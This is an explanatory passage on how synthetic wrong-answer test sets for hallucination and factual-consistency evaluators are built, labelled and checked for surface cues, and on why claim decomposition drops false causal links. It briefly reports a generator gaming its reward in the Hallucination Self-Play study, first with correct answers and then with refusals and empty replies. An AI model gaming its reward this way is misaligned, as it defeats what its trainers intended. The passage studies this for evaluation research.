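Edits that change nothing important are fairly common. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, trained a model to falsify summaries and checked 200 of the results. Between 14% and 19% were still consistent with the article, depending on the kind of error requested, sometimes because the model had produced a phrase close to the original or the original phrase itself. Gharsallah and colleagues warn that in long answers, an edit to a side detail can leave the main point intact.

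A second error can slip in with the first:

> The filters cut roadside soot by 30% in 2023, when a bridge closure also cut traffic.

This answer gives both a false cause and a wrong year. An evaluator that only compares dates will reject it, which will raise the evaluator's detection rate for causal confusion even though it cannot detect false causes.

An edit may also introduce an unwanted error by contradicting the rest of the answer. In one of Gharsallah and colleagues' examples, about Independence Day in the United States, the first altered version changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from 4 July to 5 August. It still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and still says that a vote on 2 July took place "two days earlier", so a reader can notice that something is wrong without a reference.

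Finally, the type can change:

> Roadside soot fell 30% the next year, when a bridge closure left traffic unchanged.

A model might write this sentence to remove the rival explanation for the drop. The sentence contradicts the reference about traffic but makes no causal claim, so it belongs under contradiction. Because the answer is still wrong, a reviewer who checks only whether it is consistent with the reference will accept it as a good negative sample. The mislabeling affects only the scores for the two error types.

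Models often insert the wrong type of error. When Utama and colleagues asked for errors that add information from outside the article, only 65% of the results were of that type. For HAD, Xu, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of 11 types and then check the edits against written criteria, which 82.3% passed. When people examined a sample of the edits, they judged that only 66.37% met the definition and all the criteria. The group had expected that GPT-4o would sometimes ignore instructions, misunderstand the types or mark words wrongly, and having it check its own edits evidently did not remove these problems.

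### Other ways to make the errors

Rules give exact control over what changes but little over whether the result makes sense. For FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues used a program that replaced names and numbers with others from the source article, swapped pronouns for similar ones, and added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was". One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said", which few readers would believe even without seeing the article.

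In the Arle answer, the number rule could easily turn 40 buses into 12. The negation rule would do nothing, because the answer contains no auxiliary verbs. None of the rules can create a false cause. Kryściński and colleagues also duplicated or deleted random words in both correct and incorrect examples, to train their evaluator to handle the clumsy output of summarisation models at the time. For a test set of answers by current models, this step would only make the text less realistic.

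Trained generators write more varied errors. Utama and colleagues had no wrong summaries to train one on, so they trained it to restore correct summaries. A program extracted the actions and participants from a news article and its summary, shuffled them into lists and blanked out parts of the summary. The generator learned to fill the blanks from the lists. To get errors, the researchers then removed the correct phrases from the lists, so the generator had to fill the blanks with something else. In their example, the correct summary was that two Pennsylvania judges had pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. The generator wrote that many of the children faced the charges.

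The blanks determine where the error goes, and about 95% of the checked errors were in the right place. A code word in the input sets the type of error, but there are only two types, misusing material from the article and adding material from outside it, so a false cause has no code of its own. The generator also tended to copy from the article even when the code was for adding outside material, probably because copying is easier.

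Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, also blanked out phrases, for a system named FactEdit. Their model generates a list of phrases for each blank, ranked by probability. They assumed the most probable phrases would usually be right, so they used those ranked 5th to 15th. In a check of 500 examples, more than 90% of the replacements were wrong.

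FactEdit's method controls where the error goes but not which type it is. If the blank in the Arle answer replaces "roadside soot", the model might fill it with "traffic noise", which is conceptual substitution, or "roadside pollution", which is overgeneralisation. It might also fill it with "soot near roads", which is not an error. This matters less for training a model to correct errors, which was FactEdit's purpose, than it would for a test that scores each error type separately.

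Other researchers generate several candidates and select among them. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some relevant text, and had it write a plausible wrong answer. For question answering, the prompt described four kinds of mistake: contradicting the text, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion that the text does not support. It also limited the wrong answer to about five words more than the right one, so that length would not reveal which was wrong. ChatGPT wrote one candidate after receiving all the instructions at once and another after receiving them in stages.

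ChatGPT was then asked to choose the correct answer from the two candidates. Since both were supposed to be wrong, it should have chosen the more convincing one. But if one candidate happened to be right, ChatGPT would tend to choose it, and a correct answer would enter the set labelled "wrong". The prompt also gives only loose control over the type of error. Two of the four types, misunderstanding the question and answering at the wrong level of detail, can leave every statement consistent with the text.

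These methods mostly change a name, a number or a phrase. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with claims that depend on several facts at once. A model breaks a correct claim into steps, each of which looks up a fact, checks a statement or combines earlier results into a conclusion. The method then corrupts one step and turns the sequence back into a sentence. In one example, the correct claim is that José Echegaray, whose professions included engineer and mathematician, had a wider range of professions than the English writer Graham Swift. The corrupted claim is that he had a narrower range. An evaluator has to compare the two men to find the error, because no single fact about either of them is wrong.

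Zhu and colleagues corrupt only one step at a time, so that errors do not interact and the sentence stays coherent. They then apply five filters, which check that the result has a suitable length, differs from the original, still needs at least two steps of reasoning, is fluent and contradicts the evidence. Filtering improved the data. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a small correction model whose training started from filtered examples scored 0.62 on one set of claims, compared with 0.48 for the same kind of model without filtering. The filters don't catch everything, though, and another of the published claims contains the garbled words "isn't recorded by Fergie that was produced by Polow da Don".

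Of these methods, CECOR's comes closest to what a test of logical errors needs, but it would struggle with the Arle edit. The correct Arle answer contains no causal step to corrupt, so someone would have to add one. CECOR's last filter would then probably discard the result, because the reference does not rule out that the filters caused the whole drop. CECOR therefore works better for reversed causes than for added ones. A prompt with a definition and examples, as in Face4RAG, can be used to produce either, but more of the edits miss their target.

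### Setting the difficulty

The simplest way to control difficulty is to describe it in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues did with their levels of hallucination. *RAGStress* (2026) does the same with corrupted documents instead of corrupted answers. It prompts Claude 3 Haiku to make subtle, moderate or obvious changes. Each level was meant to be a different kind of change, not just more of the same edit. But a label such as "subtle" only describes the request, and how hard the error is to find depends on what the model wrote.

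Counting the altered facts gives a more objective scale. Gharsallah and colleagues have a language model rank the facts in an answer by importance and then divide most of them into four groups, each with a mixture of major and minor facts. Altering one group after another gives four versions with more and more errors, and in the last only about 20% of the facts are still right. The scale is good for testing whether an evaluator's score falls steadily as an answer gets worse. It is less useful for finding blind spots, because the versions with the most errors are the easiest to reject.

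Test-makers can also select for difficulty by testing the edits on evaluators. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which studies errors in computer code, defines a "fool rate" as the share of a panel of judges that accept a wrong sample as correct. Test-makers could keep only edits with a high fool rate, but an edit that fools every judge may be a very subtle error or not an error at all. The fool rate cannot distinguish between these cases, so wrong labels will be concentrated among the hardest items.

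ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval and selected the ones it judged most convincing, yet it classified only 62.59% of the question-answering samples correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were too similar to the right ones. Some of the labels may also have been wrong. The selection probably also made the set harder for ChatGPT than for an equally good model that had taken no part in it.

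Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, go further and train the generator to produce difficult errors. An evaluator judges each wrong answer ten times. If s is the share of attempts in which it finds an error, the generator's reward is

reward = 0 if s = 0, and 1 − s otherwise.

An error scores zero if the evaluator finds it in every attempt, and 0.9 if the evaluator finds it in only one attempt out of ten. An error that the evaluator never finds also scores zero, because the researchers want examples from which the evaluator can still learn.

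If this is the only reward, the generator can exploit it by writing correct answers. The evaluator rightly accepts them nearly every time, but an occasional false alarm is enough for a high reward. Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it lacks the known correct answer or mentions a name or other specific item that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then began producing refusals and empty replies, so the researchers added a penalty for those.

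Their checks discourage the generator from making logical errors. Suppose the question is how much roadside soot fell in Arle. The answer "The filters cut roadside soot by 30%" includes the correct figure and introduces no new names, so it would earn no reward, even though it attributes the drop to the wrong cause. A generator trained this way would learn to make difficult errors, but mainly of the kinds that a simple check can confirm.

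### One error or several

If a seed answer and its negative sample differ by a single error, an evaluator that accepts the seed and rejects the negative sample must have reacted to the edit, unless the difference comes from random variation in its verdicts. If the negative sample contains two errors, the verdict doesn't show which one the evaluator found.

Extra errors also raise the detection rate, so an evaluator that misses most individual errors can look quite good on answers that contain several. Suppose an evaluator checks an answer piece by piece, rejects it if any piece fails, and has a 40% chance of catching each faulty piece. If the chances are independent, it will reject 40% of answers with one faulty piece, 64% of those with two and 78% of those with three.

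Single errors can be unrealistic because models' own mistakes are often connected. A model that credits the filters with Arle's cleaner air might also recommend filters for every bus in the town, and would probably leave out the bridge closure, which does not fit its account. The constructed answer is accurate apart from the false cause, which appears right next to the fact that casts doubt on it. Belikova and Rykov note more generally that the errors in a synthetic set reflect the procedure that created them.

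Most of the wrong answers among Face4RAG's natural answers had errors from only one family, but often in several places. The shares of the error families among the wrong answers add up to about 109%, so at most about 9% of these answers had errors from more than one family. Annotators split each answer into short segments and judged them separately. They found 14.4% of the 6,143 segments inconsistent with the reference, or about two for every wrong answer.

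The synthetic answers contain even more errors. Of their 6,737 segments, 44.2% are inconsistent, so the roughly 905 negative samples average 3.3 faulty segments each, in answers that average about five segments. Off-topic answers and sentence-level contradictions explain part of this, and a single edit sometimes affects two segments. Even if every segment in every hallucination and contradiction were wrong, the other negative samples would still average about two faulty segments. Face4RAG's detection rates therefore often measure how well an evaluator rejects an answer with several faults, which is easier than finding one false cause in an otherwise correct answer.

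## Checking the labels and removing surface cues

Xu and colleagues know which error they asked GPT-4 to add to each answer, but some edits leave the answer correct and others introduce the wrong type of error. The seeds can be faulty too, in which case an answer counted as a positive sample is wrong. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues argue that inserting errors gives test-makers only the "illusion" of control over their labels. Someone therefore has to check the finished answers against the reference.

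### How people checked Face4RAG

Xu and colleagues had 12 people, whom they describe as experts, label the answers. An annotator split each answer into segments, decided whether the reference supported each segment, and recorded the evidence for each decision. A single unsupported segment made the whole answer a negative sample.

Suppose an annotator reads that Arle's filters cut roadside soot by 30%. To give evidence, the annotator has to find the sentence about soot in the reference, which also mentions the bridge closure. An annotator who skimmed the answer might recognise the 30% and move on.

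The method can miss logical errors, because the error may lie in the connection between two segments. If an answer reads "Arle fitted filters to its buses. As a result, roadside soot fell 30%", an annotator could treat the filters and the drop in soot as separate facts. The reference supports both, so the annotator would miss the false causal claim. Xu and colleagues criticise automatic evaluators for losing logical connections in this way, but they don't explain how their annotators avoided the same problem.

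The paper also doesn't report how many people judged each answer, how often they agreed, or how many of the intended labels were wrong. For the natural answers, annotators chose an error type whenever they found an inconsistency. For the synthetic answers, the paper describes only a consistency check, so the error type apparently comes from the prompt, and an edit with the wrong type of error would have passed. This mistake is common even when people write the errors, as in BUMP, where the rate was 16%. Agreement figures for each type would show which types people can reliably tell apart. Some test-makers publish agreement figures, such as the 0.86 for REFLECT, a test set for judges.

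Failed edits that stay in the set as negative samples also favour some evaluators over others. Let *m* be the share of negative samples of one type that are really consistent. If an evaluator rejects a share *d* of the truly wrong answers and a share *f* of the consistent ones, its measured detection rate is

(1 − m)d + mf

Suppose two evaluators both catch 80% of real errors, but 20% of the edits failed and left the answer consistent. An evaluator that rejects 5% of consistent answers will have a measured detection rate of 65%, while one that rejects 50% of them will have a rate of 74%. The second looks better at finding errors only because it raises more false alarms.

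### How often people get the labels wrong

Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, with detailed feedback, to label TRIVIA+, their set of natural errors. By the end of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that the long references made the task especially hard.

They responded by collecting more labels. Annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The last label was for remarks that make no factual claim relevant to the question. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the researchers used a statistical model to identify the least reliable annotators, removed several of them, and had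 three people label each sample. Even so, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was only 0.46 in cases with three independent votes.

TRIVIA+ gives each answer the label of its worst sentence. This follows from the definition of factual consistency, but small error rates add up across an answer. Answers in Face4RAG average roughly five segments. If an annotator wrongly flags 2% of supported segments, and these mistakes are independent, about 10% of consistent answers with five segments will be labelled as wrong.

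Chen and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels of TRIVIA+ and scored the same evaluators again to find out how much bad labels distort a test. One version used the labels of selected annotators wherever these differed from the final ones, another used dissenting labels picked at random from all annotators, and a third flipped labels at random. Each version changed 15% of the labels. They also tried using a language model instead of human annotators, and its labels were right 74.9% of the time.

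The table gives F1 scores for three of the evaluators. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong answers that an evaluator rejects and the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect evaluator scores 1.

| Labels used for scoring | Judge | Judge with three examples in its prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Selected annotators' dissenting labels | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
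| Random dissenting labels | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| A language model's labels | not applicable | 0.929 | 0.708 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered every score and changed the ranking. The fine-tuned model came last of the three with the human labels and first with the flipped ones. The gaps are small, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, but a test set with 15% wrong labels can't show which of these evaluators is best.

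The bottom row is most relevant to anyone considering skipping the human check. The language model that produced those labels had the same prompt as the judge, and the judge with three examples uses an extended version of that prompt. Its score of 0.929 therefore mostly measures how often two similar judges agree, including when both are wrong. GPT-4 wrote Face4RAG's errors, and several of the evaluators that Xu and colleagues tested also run on GPT-4. If GPT-4 had checked the labels too, the results might not have shown which errors it misses.

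### Labels for whole texts

Many older test sets have one human label for each summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people who label a whole text tend to forgive a single error in it. Suppose an answer about Arle has three sentences, one of them wrong, and each sentence scores 1 if the reference supports it and 0 if not. Factual consistency is defined as the minimum score, which is 0 here, so the answer fails. An annotator who judges by overall impression acts more as if taking the mean, 0.67, and may accept the answer.

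They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared the existing labels with the minimum and the mean of these verdicts. The labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. However, the correlations were weak. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, they were 0.19 for the minimum and 0.24 for the mean on AggreFact-Other, a collection of summaries from several sources.

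Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with hand labels for 492 sentences and found error rates from about 10% to 29%. They calculated that these rates are too low to explain the result.

In AggreFact-Other, 40% of the summaries labelled as faithful had at least one sentence that all five models flagged as unsupported. A reviewer compared 28 of the flagged sentences with their sources and found that 22 were unsupported.

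The labels on HaluEval's summaries, another of the four collections, come from how the set was built, although Zhang and colleagues treat them as human judgements. ChatGPT wrote the wrong summaries on request, and the supposedly correct ones are reference summaries from a collection of news articles. All five models flagged a sentence in 14% of the supposedly correct summaries. The reviewer checked 27 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 24 were unsupported. Some contained leftover text from the news website. The review of HaluEval therefore mostly found faulty seeds, which a test-maker has to look for before making any edits.

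Checking an answer piece by piece, as Face4RAG's annotators did, should make averaging less likely but may not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency within sentences, as people had marked some sentences as supported that contained a smaller, unsupported claim. Face4RAG's segments are 45 characters long on average, which in Chinese is enough for several claims.

### Recognising wrong answers without the reference

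A test can also mislead even when every label is right. If the negative samples are usually longer than the positive ones, an evaluator that rejects long answers will do well without comparing any answer with the reference. A feature that gives away the negative samples in this way is called a surface cue.

An answer's length can help indicate whether it is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines methods for detecting wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, using answers that the models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave without documents. GPT-4o mini decided which answers were wrong. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

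These are the average results when the models had received a few example questions:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers to the question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore, which compares the model's internal states across several answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |

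Average length beat EigenScore on Mistral's answers and came close to it on Llama's. EigenScore may depend heavily on length, since its scores correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

The same paper plots answer lengths in HaluEval, where the wrong answers also tend to be longer, but it doesn't report how well length alone would identify them. Li and colleagues' prompt allowed about five extra words, which are easy to notice when the right answer is a single name.

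The main results in *The Illusion of Progress* concern natural errors, so the link between length and error does not come only from careless test-making. A longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. Among Face4RAG's natural answers, GPT-4's averaged 359 characters and 40% were inconsistent, while GPT-3.5's averaged 161 characters and 27.5% were inconsistent. The relationship is loose, though, since Alpaca2 had the highest error rate, 47%, with answers averaging only 189 characters. An evaluator in everyday use may reasonably treat long answers as more likely to be wrong, but a test of whether it can compare an answer with a reference has to remove length as a cue.

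Wording can also reveal errors. Causal confusion often needs a phrase such as "led to" or "as a result". If positive samples rarely contain causal claims, an evaluator can detect the error from those phrases alone. An edit can also be implausible or contradict facts that a language model learned in training. An evaluator may then reject the answer for a sensible reason without showing that it can check an answer against a reference.

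Evaluators trained on part of a test set are most at risk of learning its cues. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested Mistral-7B separately on several sets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, compared with 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which both contain natural errors. HaluEval's errors might be easier to detect, but a nearly perfect score is a good reason to look for cues. Xu and colleagues tested only prompted models with no training on Face4RAG, so those evaluators couldn't learn its cues, though they could still react to an answer that sounded odd.

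### Making right and wrong answers look alike

The simplest precaution is to have the same model write both the correct and the wrong answers. Xu and colleagues did this only in part, since their roughly 390 positive samples included the original WebCPM answers as well as GPT-4's synonym swaps, paraphrases and summaries.

Some difference in style therefore remains. GPT-4 wrote or rewrote every negative sample, but some positive samples are apparently unedited original answers, so an evaluator could safely accept any answer that doesn't sound like GPT-4. The paper doesn't give the number of unedited answers. Leaving them out, or having GPT-4 rewrite them too, would remove this difference.

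A closer match would pair each perturbation with a harmless edit of the same sentence. For the Arle answer, one prompt could ask for a false cause and another for a change of wording that keeps the meaning:

> The filters cut roadside soot by 30% the next year, when a bridge closure also cut traffic.

> Roadside soot dropped by 30% the following year, when the closure of a bridge also reduced traffic.

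Both sentences come from the same model and seed, and both contain a causal claim because the reference includes one (that the bridge closure cut traffic). An evaluator that rejects every causal claim would reject both sentences and fail to tell them apart.

People also have to check the edits meant to be harmless. A model may substitute "pollution" for "soot" as a synonym, but this is an overgeneralisation. Summaries of the reference are even riskier, because summarising is one of the tasks in which language models make natural errors.

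The next surface cue to remove is length. The hallucination "A filter grant requires a safety inspection and covers half the cost" adds five words to the original sentence. A positive sample of the same length could end "and isn't available without one", which follows from the reference. After making such pairs, the test-maker can calculate the AUROC of length alone, which should be close to 0.5. This has to be done separately for each error type, because if hallucinations make answers longer and conflations make them shorter, the overall figure could be 0.5 even though length helps to identify both. Xu and colleagues report an average of 289 characters for the synthetic answers but no separate figures for positive and negative samples.

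Using several models to write the errors makes the test set less dependent on any one model's habits. The benefit may be small, since in *HalluPeer* (2026), a test set of peer reviews with inserted errors, switching to models that the detectors had not trained on changed F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average in one of its three tasks. However, such a test can't reveal a cue that all the models share, such as a tendency to lengthen an answer when inserting an error, and adding more models won't remove that cue.

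### The answer-only baseline

The most direct way to look for remaining cues is to run an answer-only baseline, an evaluator that receives the answer, and perhaps the question, but no reference to check the answer against. It should do little better than guessing.

Utama and colleagues ran this test on their own synthetic summaries and on two earlier sets, the training data for FactCC and DocNLI, which includes news summaries with words and sentences replaced. They trained several models to tell right from wrong using the summaries alone. The table shows the percentage that each model classified correctly.

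| Set | Always choosing the more common label | Simple model using average word meanings | RoBERTa, a stronger language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 50.8 | 60.4 | 82.2 |
| DocNLI | 53.6 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| FALSESUM | 50.0 | 56.1 | 69.4 |

The errors in FALSESUM were the hardest to detect this way, as its makers had intended, but RoBERTa still classified more than two thirds of the summaries correctly. The results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline, and someone who had tried only the simple model might have considered FactCC fairly clean.

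A thorough version of the test would use two baselines, a trained classifier and a strong language model with a prompt. The classifier can find patterns of style that a person would overlook, and the language model can recognise implausible statements and facts it learned in training. All versions of one seed have to go into the same part of the classifier's data, training or test. Otherwise the classifier could memorise the correct answer during training and reject anything that differs from it.

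Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tried a quicker variant on HaluEval. They trained a model with the references and then removed the references for the test. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on answers to questions. They conclude from the average over all tasks that the model does compare texts. That is plausible for the summaries, but the model apparently hardly needed the references for answers to questions, perhaps because, as they suggest, many wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers.

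It is harder to say how high a baseline can score before a test set becomes useless. One precedent is *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which flags any detector whose score on a set is within 0.05 of a control's. The control measures how much wording a wrong answer shares with the correct one, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It isn't an answer-only baseline, because it uses the correct answer, but the same margin could apply to one.

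The margin between the detectors and the control isn't enough by itself to judge a test set. On RAGTruth, the control scored about 0.50, and all 22 detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Many of those scores are within 0.05 of the control only because the detectors could hardly find the errors, which is no reason to reject RAGTruth.

A reasonable rule would therefore disqualify a test set as evidence that evaluators check the reference if the best answer-only baseline clearly beats chance and the best evaluator with the reference leads it by less than 0.05. The same rule can be applied to a single error type. HaluEval's question-answering part fails, with 0.96 against 0.97. Its summaries pass on these figures, because the answer-only F1 of 0.73 is not much better than the 0.67 from rejecting every summary when half of them are wrong. However, a model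 trained without the references from the start might do better, and would be the fairer test.

A set like FALSESUM, where the baseline is well above chance but far from perfect, can still be useful if its makers publish the baseline's score next to the evaluators' scores, so that readers can see how much the reference adds. Xu and colleagues did not publish a baseline score for Face4RAG, but they released the data, so others can run the baseline themselves.

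## How evaluators take an answer apart, and which errors slip through

An answer of a few sentences can contain 20 claims, and a language model that judges them all at once may overlook a wrong one. Most evaluators therefore use decomposition: a language model splits the answer into smaller statements, then the same model or another one compares them with the reference. This works well for an error inside one statement, such as a wrong number. But a false causal claim links two statements, so splitting the answer can remove the error before the evaluator checks for it.

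Xu and colleagues ran four evaluators of this kind on Face4RAG, found that they missed many logical errors, and built a fifth to catch those errors.

### Four ways to split an answer

FActScore works with atomic facts, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, breaks each sentence of the answer into such facts. A judge then receives one fact at a time, together with passages from a trusted source, and decides whether it is true or false. The score of an answer *y* is

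f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, checked against Wikipedia. They chose units smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore gives every fact the same weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, so an answer with 20 facts whose only error is a false cause would still score 95%. Human experts who revised the facts InstructGPT had split out divided them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model apparently split too finely more often than too coarsely.

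*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluator made for retrieval-augmented answers that uses two prompts. With the first, a language model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second contains the reference and all the statements, and the model gives a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for each statement. The score is again the share of supported statements. The method is still in use, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) applies it, among other measures, to retrieval-augmented text.

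The original test of RAGAS was fairly easy. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data. For each page, ChatGPT answered one question twice, once with the relevant text and once without it. RAGAS, running on GPT-3.5, agreed with people 95% of the time about which answer was more faithful to the page. An answer written without the text probably contains several unsupported statements, so RAGAS could do well on this test and still miss one false cause in an otherwise correct answer.

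FELM, the evaluator from the test set of the same name, divides the answer into spans of text. GPT-4 receives all the spans together with the reference and lists the numbers of any inconsistent spans. Since the spans are pieces of the answer itself, they can keep connecting words such as "because".

*RefChecker* splits an answer into triplets, each with a head, a relation and a tail. For example, "Arle fitted filters to 40 buses" could become (Arle, fitted filters to, 40 buses). A checker labels each triplet as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the reference. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) chose triplets after comparing units of different sizes, using seven checkers and 2,100 answers with human labels. Checking sentences instead of whole answers raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the three labels) by 5 points. Moving to shorter phrases like FActScore's lowered it by 3.5 points,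 partly because the phrases overlapped. Triplets did best, about 10 points above whole answers.

Triplets can leave out necessary context, such as a date. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 but false in 2022. They also warn that triplets work poorly for reasoning errors because each covers only a small part of the text.

### How a false cause disappears

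Here is a wrong answer about Arle that states the false cause with "because":

> In 2023 Arle fitted filters to 40 buses and 12 lorries. Roadside soot fell 30% the next year because Arle had fitted the filters, and a bridge closure also cut traffic.

A language model that follows instructions like those for FActScore or RAGAS could split it like this:

1. Arle fitted filters to 40 buses in 2023.
2. Arle fitted filters to 12 lorries in 2023.
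3. Roadside soot fell 30% in 2024.
4. A bridge closure cut traffic.

The reference supports all four statements, so the evaluator accepts the answer. But when the evaluator split the answer into statements, it dropped the "because" that joined the two halves, since each half is a complete sentence without it. The judge never receives that word, so a better judge would make the same mistake.

Whether a false causal claim survives decomposition depends on how it is worded. In an earlier version of this wrong answer, "The filters cut roadside soot by 30%", the verb "cut" expresses the causal claim. A decomposition will normally keep that sentence as one statement, and a triplet can also represent it, as (filters, cut by 30%, roadside soot). The judge can then check the claim against the reference and find no support. False causes are therefore most likely to be lost when a connecting word joins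 two clauses that could each stand alone.

Other logical errors can disappear in the same way. In Face4RAG's example of false inclusion, splitting the sentence into separate benefits of exercise would remove the words "such as", which contain the error.

RAGAS judges the statements together, but its second prompt includes only the statements and the reference, not the original answer. Judging them together would help only if the connections between them were still available to the judge. FELM's spans may preserve these connections, but its judge has to detect them without a separate instruction to compare causes or conditions.

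### What each evaluator missed

Xu and colleagues published their results in August 2024. They translated the evaluators' prompts into Chinese and ran FActScore and RAGAS with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and FELM with GPT-4. RefChecker also used a GPT model, but they don't specify which. The table gives the GPT-4 results where they ran both. It also includes their own evaluator, L-Face4RAG, which runs on GPT-4.

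All figures are percentages. The first row is the share of positive samples that each evaluator accepted, the middle rows are its detection rates, and the last row is its accuracy over the whole synthetic set.

| | FActScore | FELM | RAGAS | RefChecker | L-Face4RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 33.5 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 96.2 |
| Hallucination | 94.0 | 42.2 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
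| Contradiction | 100 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Entity inversion | 96.3 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 87.7 | 98.8 |
| Conflation | 68.3 | 22.2 | 52.4 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| Conceptual substitution | 97.1 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Overgeneralisation | 87.5 | 69.6 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 90.2 |
| Causal confusion | 60.7 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 |
| Confusion of conditions | 72.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| False inclusion | 51.2 | 4.9 | 53.7 | 36.6 | 51.2 |
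| Other logical error | 88.4 | 32.6 | 72.1 | 67.4 | 90.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 71.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 93.4 |

RAGAS caught 99.3% of contradictions but only half of the causal confusions, and RefChecker's results were almost the same. The set has 28 causal confusions, so each one changes the rate by 3.6 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

Of the four older evaluators, FActScore had the highest detection rate for causal confusion. But it also rejected 66.5% of the correct answers, a higher rate than for answers with causal confusion or false inclusion. Its rejections are therefore not evidence of either error.

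The number of facts probably explains much of this. Min and colleagues designed FActScore to give a percentage, so an answer with 24 of 25 facts supported would score 96%. Face4RAG requires a decision to accept or reject the answer. If one unsupported fact is enough to reject it, a judge that wrongly flags just 4% of supported facts, independently of one another, would accept only 36% of correct answers containing 25 facts. In the original tests on biographies, ChatGPT as the judge mostly erred in the other direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

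Because the evaluators differ so much in how readily they reject answers, it helps to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. An evaluator that rejects answers at random would score zero on this measure.

| | False-alarm rate | Contradiction, minus false alarms | Causal confusion, minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 66.5 | 33.5 | −5.8 |
| FELM | 22.3 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
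| RAGAS | 26.4 | 72.9 | 23.6 |
| RefChecker | 23.9 | 76.1 | 26.1 |
| L-Face4RAG | 3.8 | 96.2 | 89.1 |

L-Face4RAG and FActScore both caught 51.2% of false inclusion errors, but L-Face4RAG rejected very few correct answers, so its rejections are much better evidence that an answer is wrong.

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. An evaluator that rejected every answer would be 69.7% accurate, because that share of the answers is wrong. FELM did slightly worse than that, and FActScore only slightly better.

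A stronger model helped with some errors much more than others. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised RAGAS's detection rate from 76.9% to 94.0% for hallucinations and from 39.3% to 50.0% for causal confusion. The same change lowered FActScore's detection rate for causal confusion from 64.3% to 60.7%, and the share of correct answers it accepted from 37.3% to 33.5%. This is consistent with errors being lost when the answer is split up, after which even a better judge can't detect them. Newer models may split answers more carefully.

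Some of the difficult types are outside the logical family. Conflation, for example, is a knowledge error, and the four older evaluators caught only between 22.2% and 68.3% of cases. Lost connections are a less obvious explanation here, because a full split of the Arle conflation would include "The lorries mostly run in the centre", which a judge could compare with the reference. Perhaps the language model interprets the merged sentence as placing each group of vehicles correctly.

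FELM's low rate for hallucinations, 42.2%, is also unrelated to logic. It may come from FELM's original purpose of checking whether statements are true, with retrieved documents as an aid. A judge with that purpose in its prompt might accept a plausible statement that the reference doesn't mention.

### A method that keeps linked sentences together

L-Face4RAG changes both how answers are split and how the segments are checked. GPT-4 first splits the answer under three rules. It may separate sentences only if they have no strong connection in meaning or logic. If a pronoun refers to something in another segment, it must replace the pronoun with the name. It must also keep the original sentence structure as far as possible, because rewriting can introduce new errors. The prompt includes worked examples of linked sentences, pronouns and unusual formats.

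Under these rules, the second sentence of the Arle answer would stay in one piece:

> Roadside soot fell 30% the next year because Arle had fitted the filters, and a bridge closure also cut traffic.

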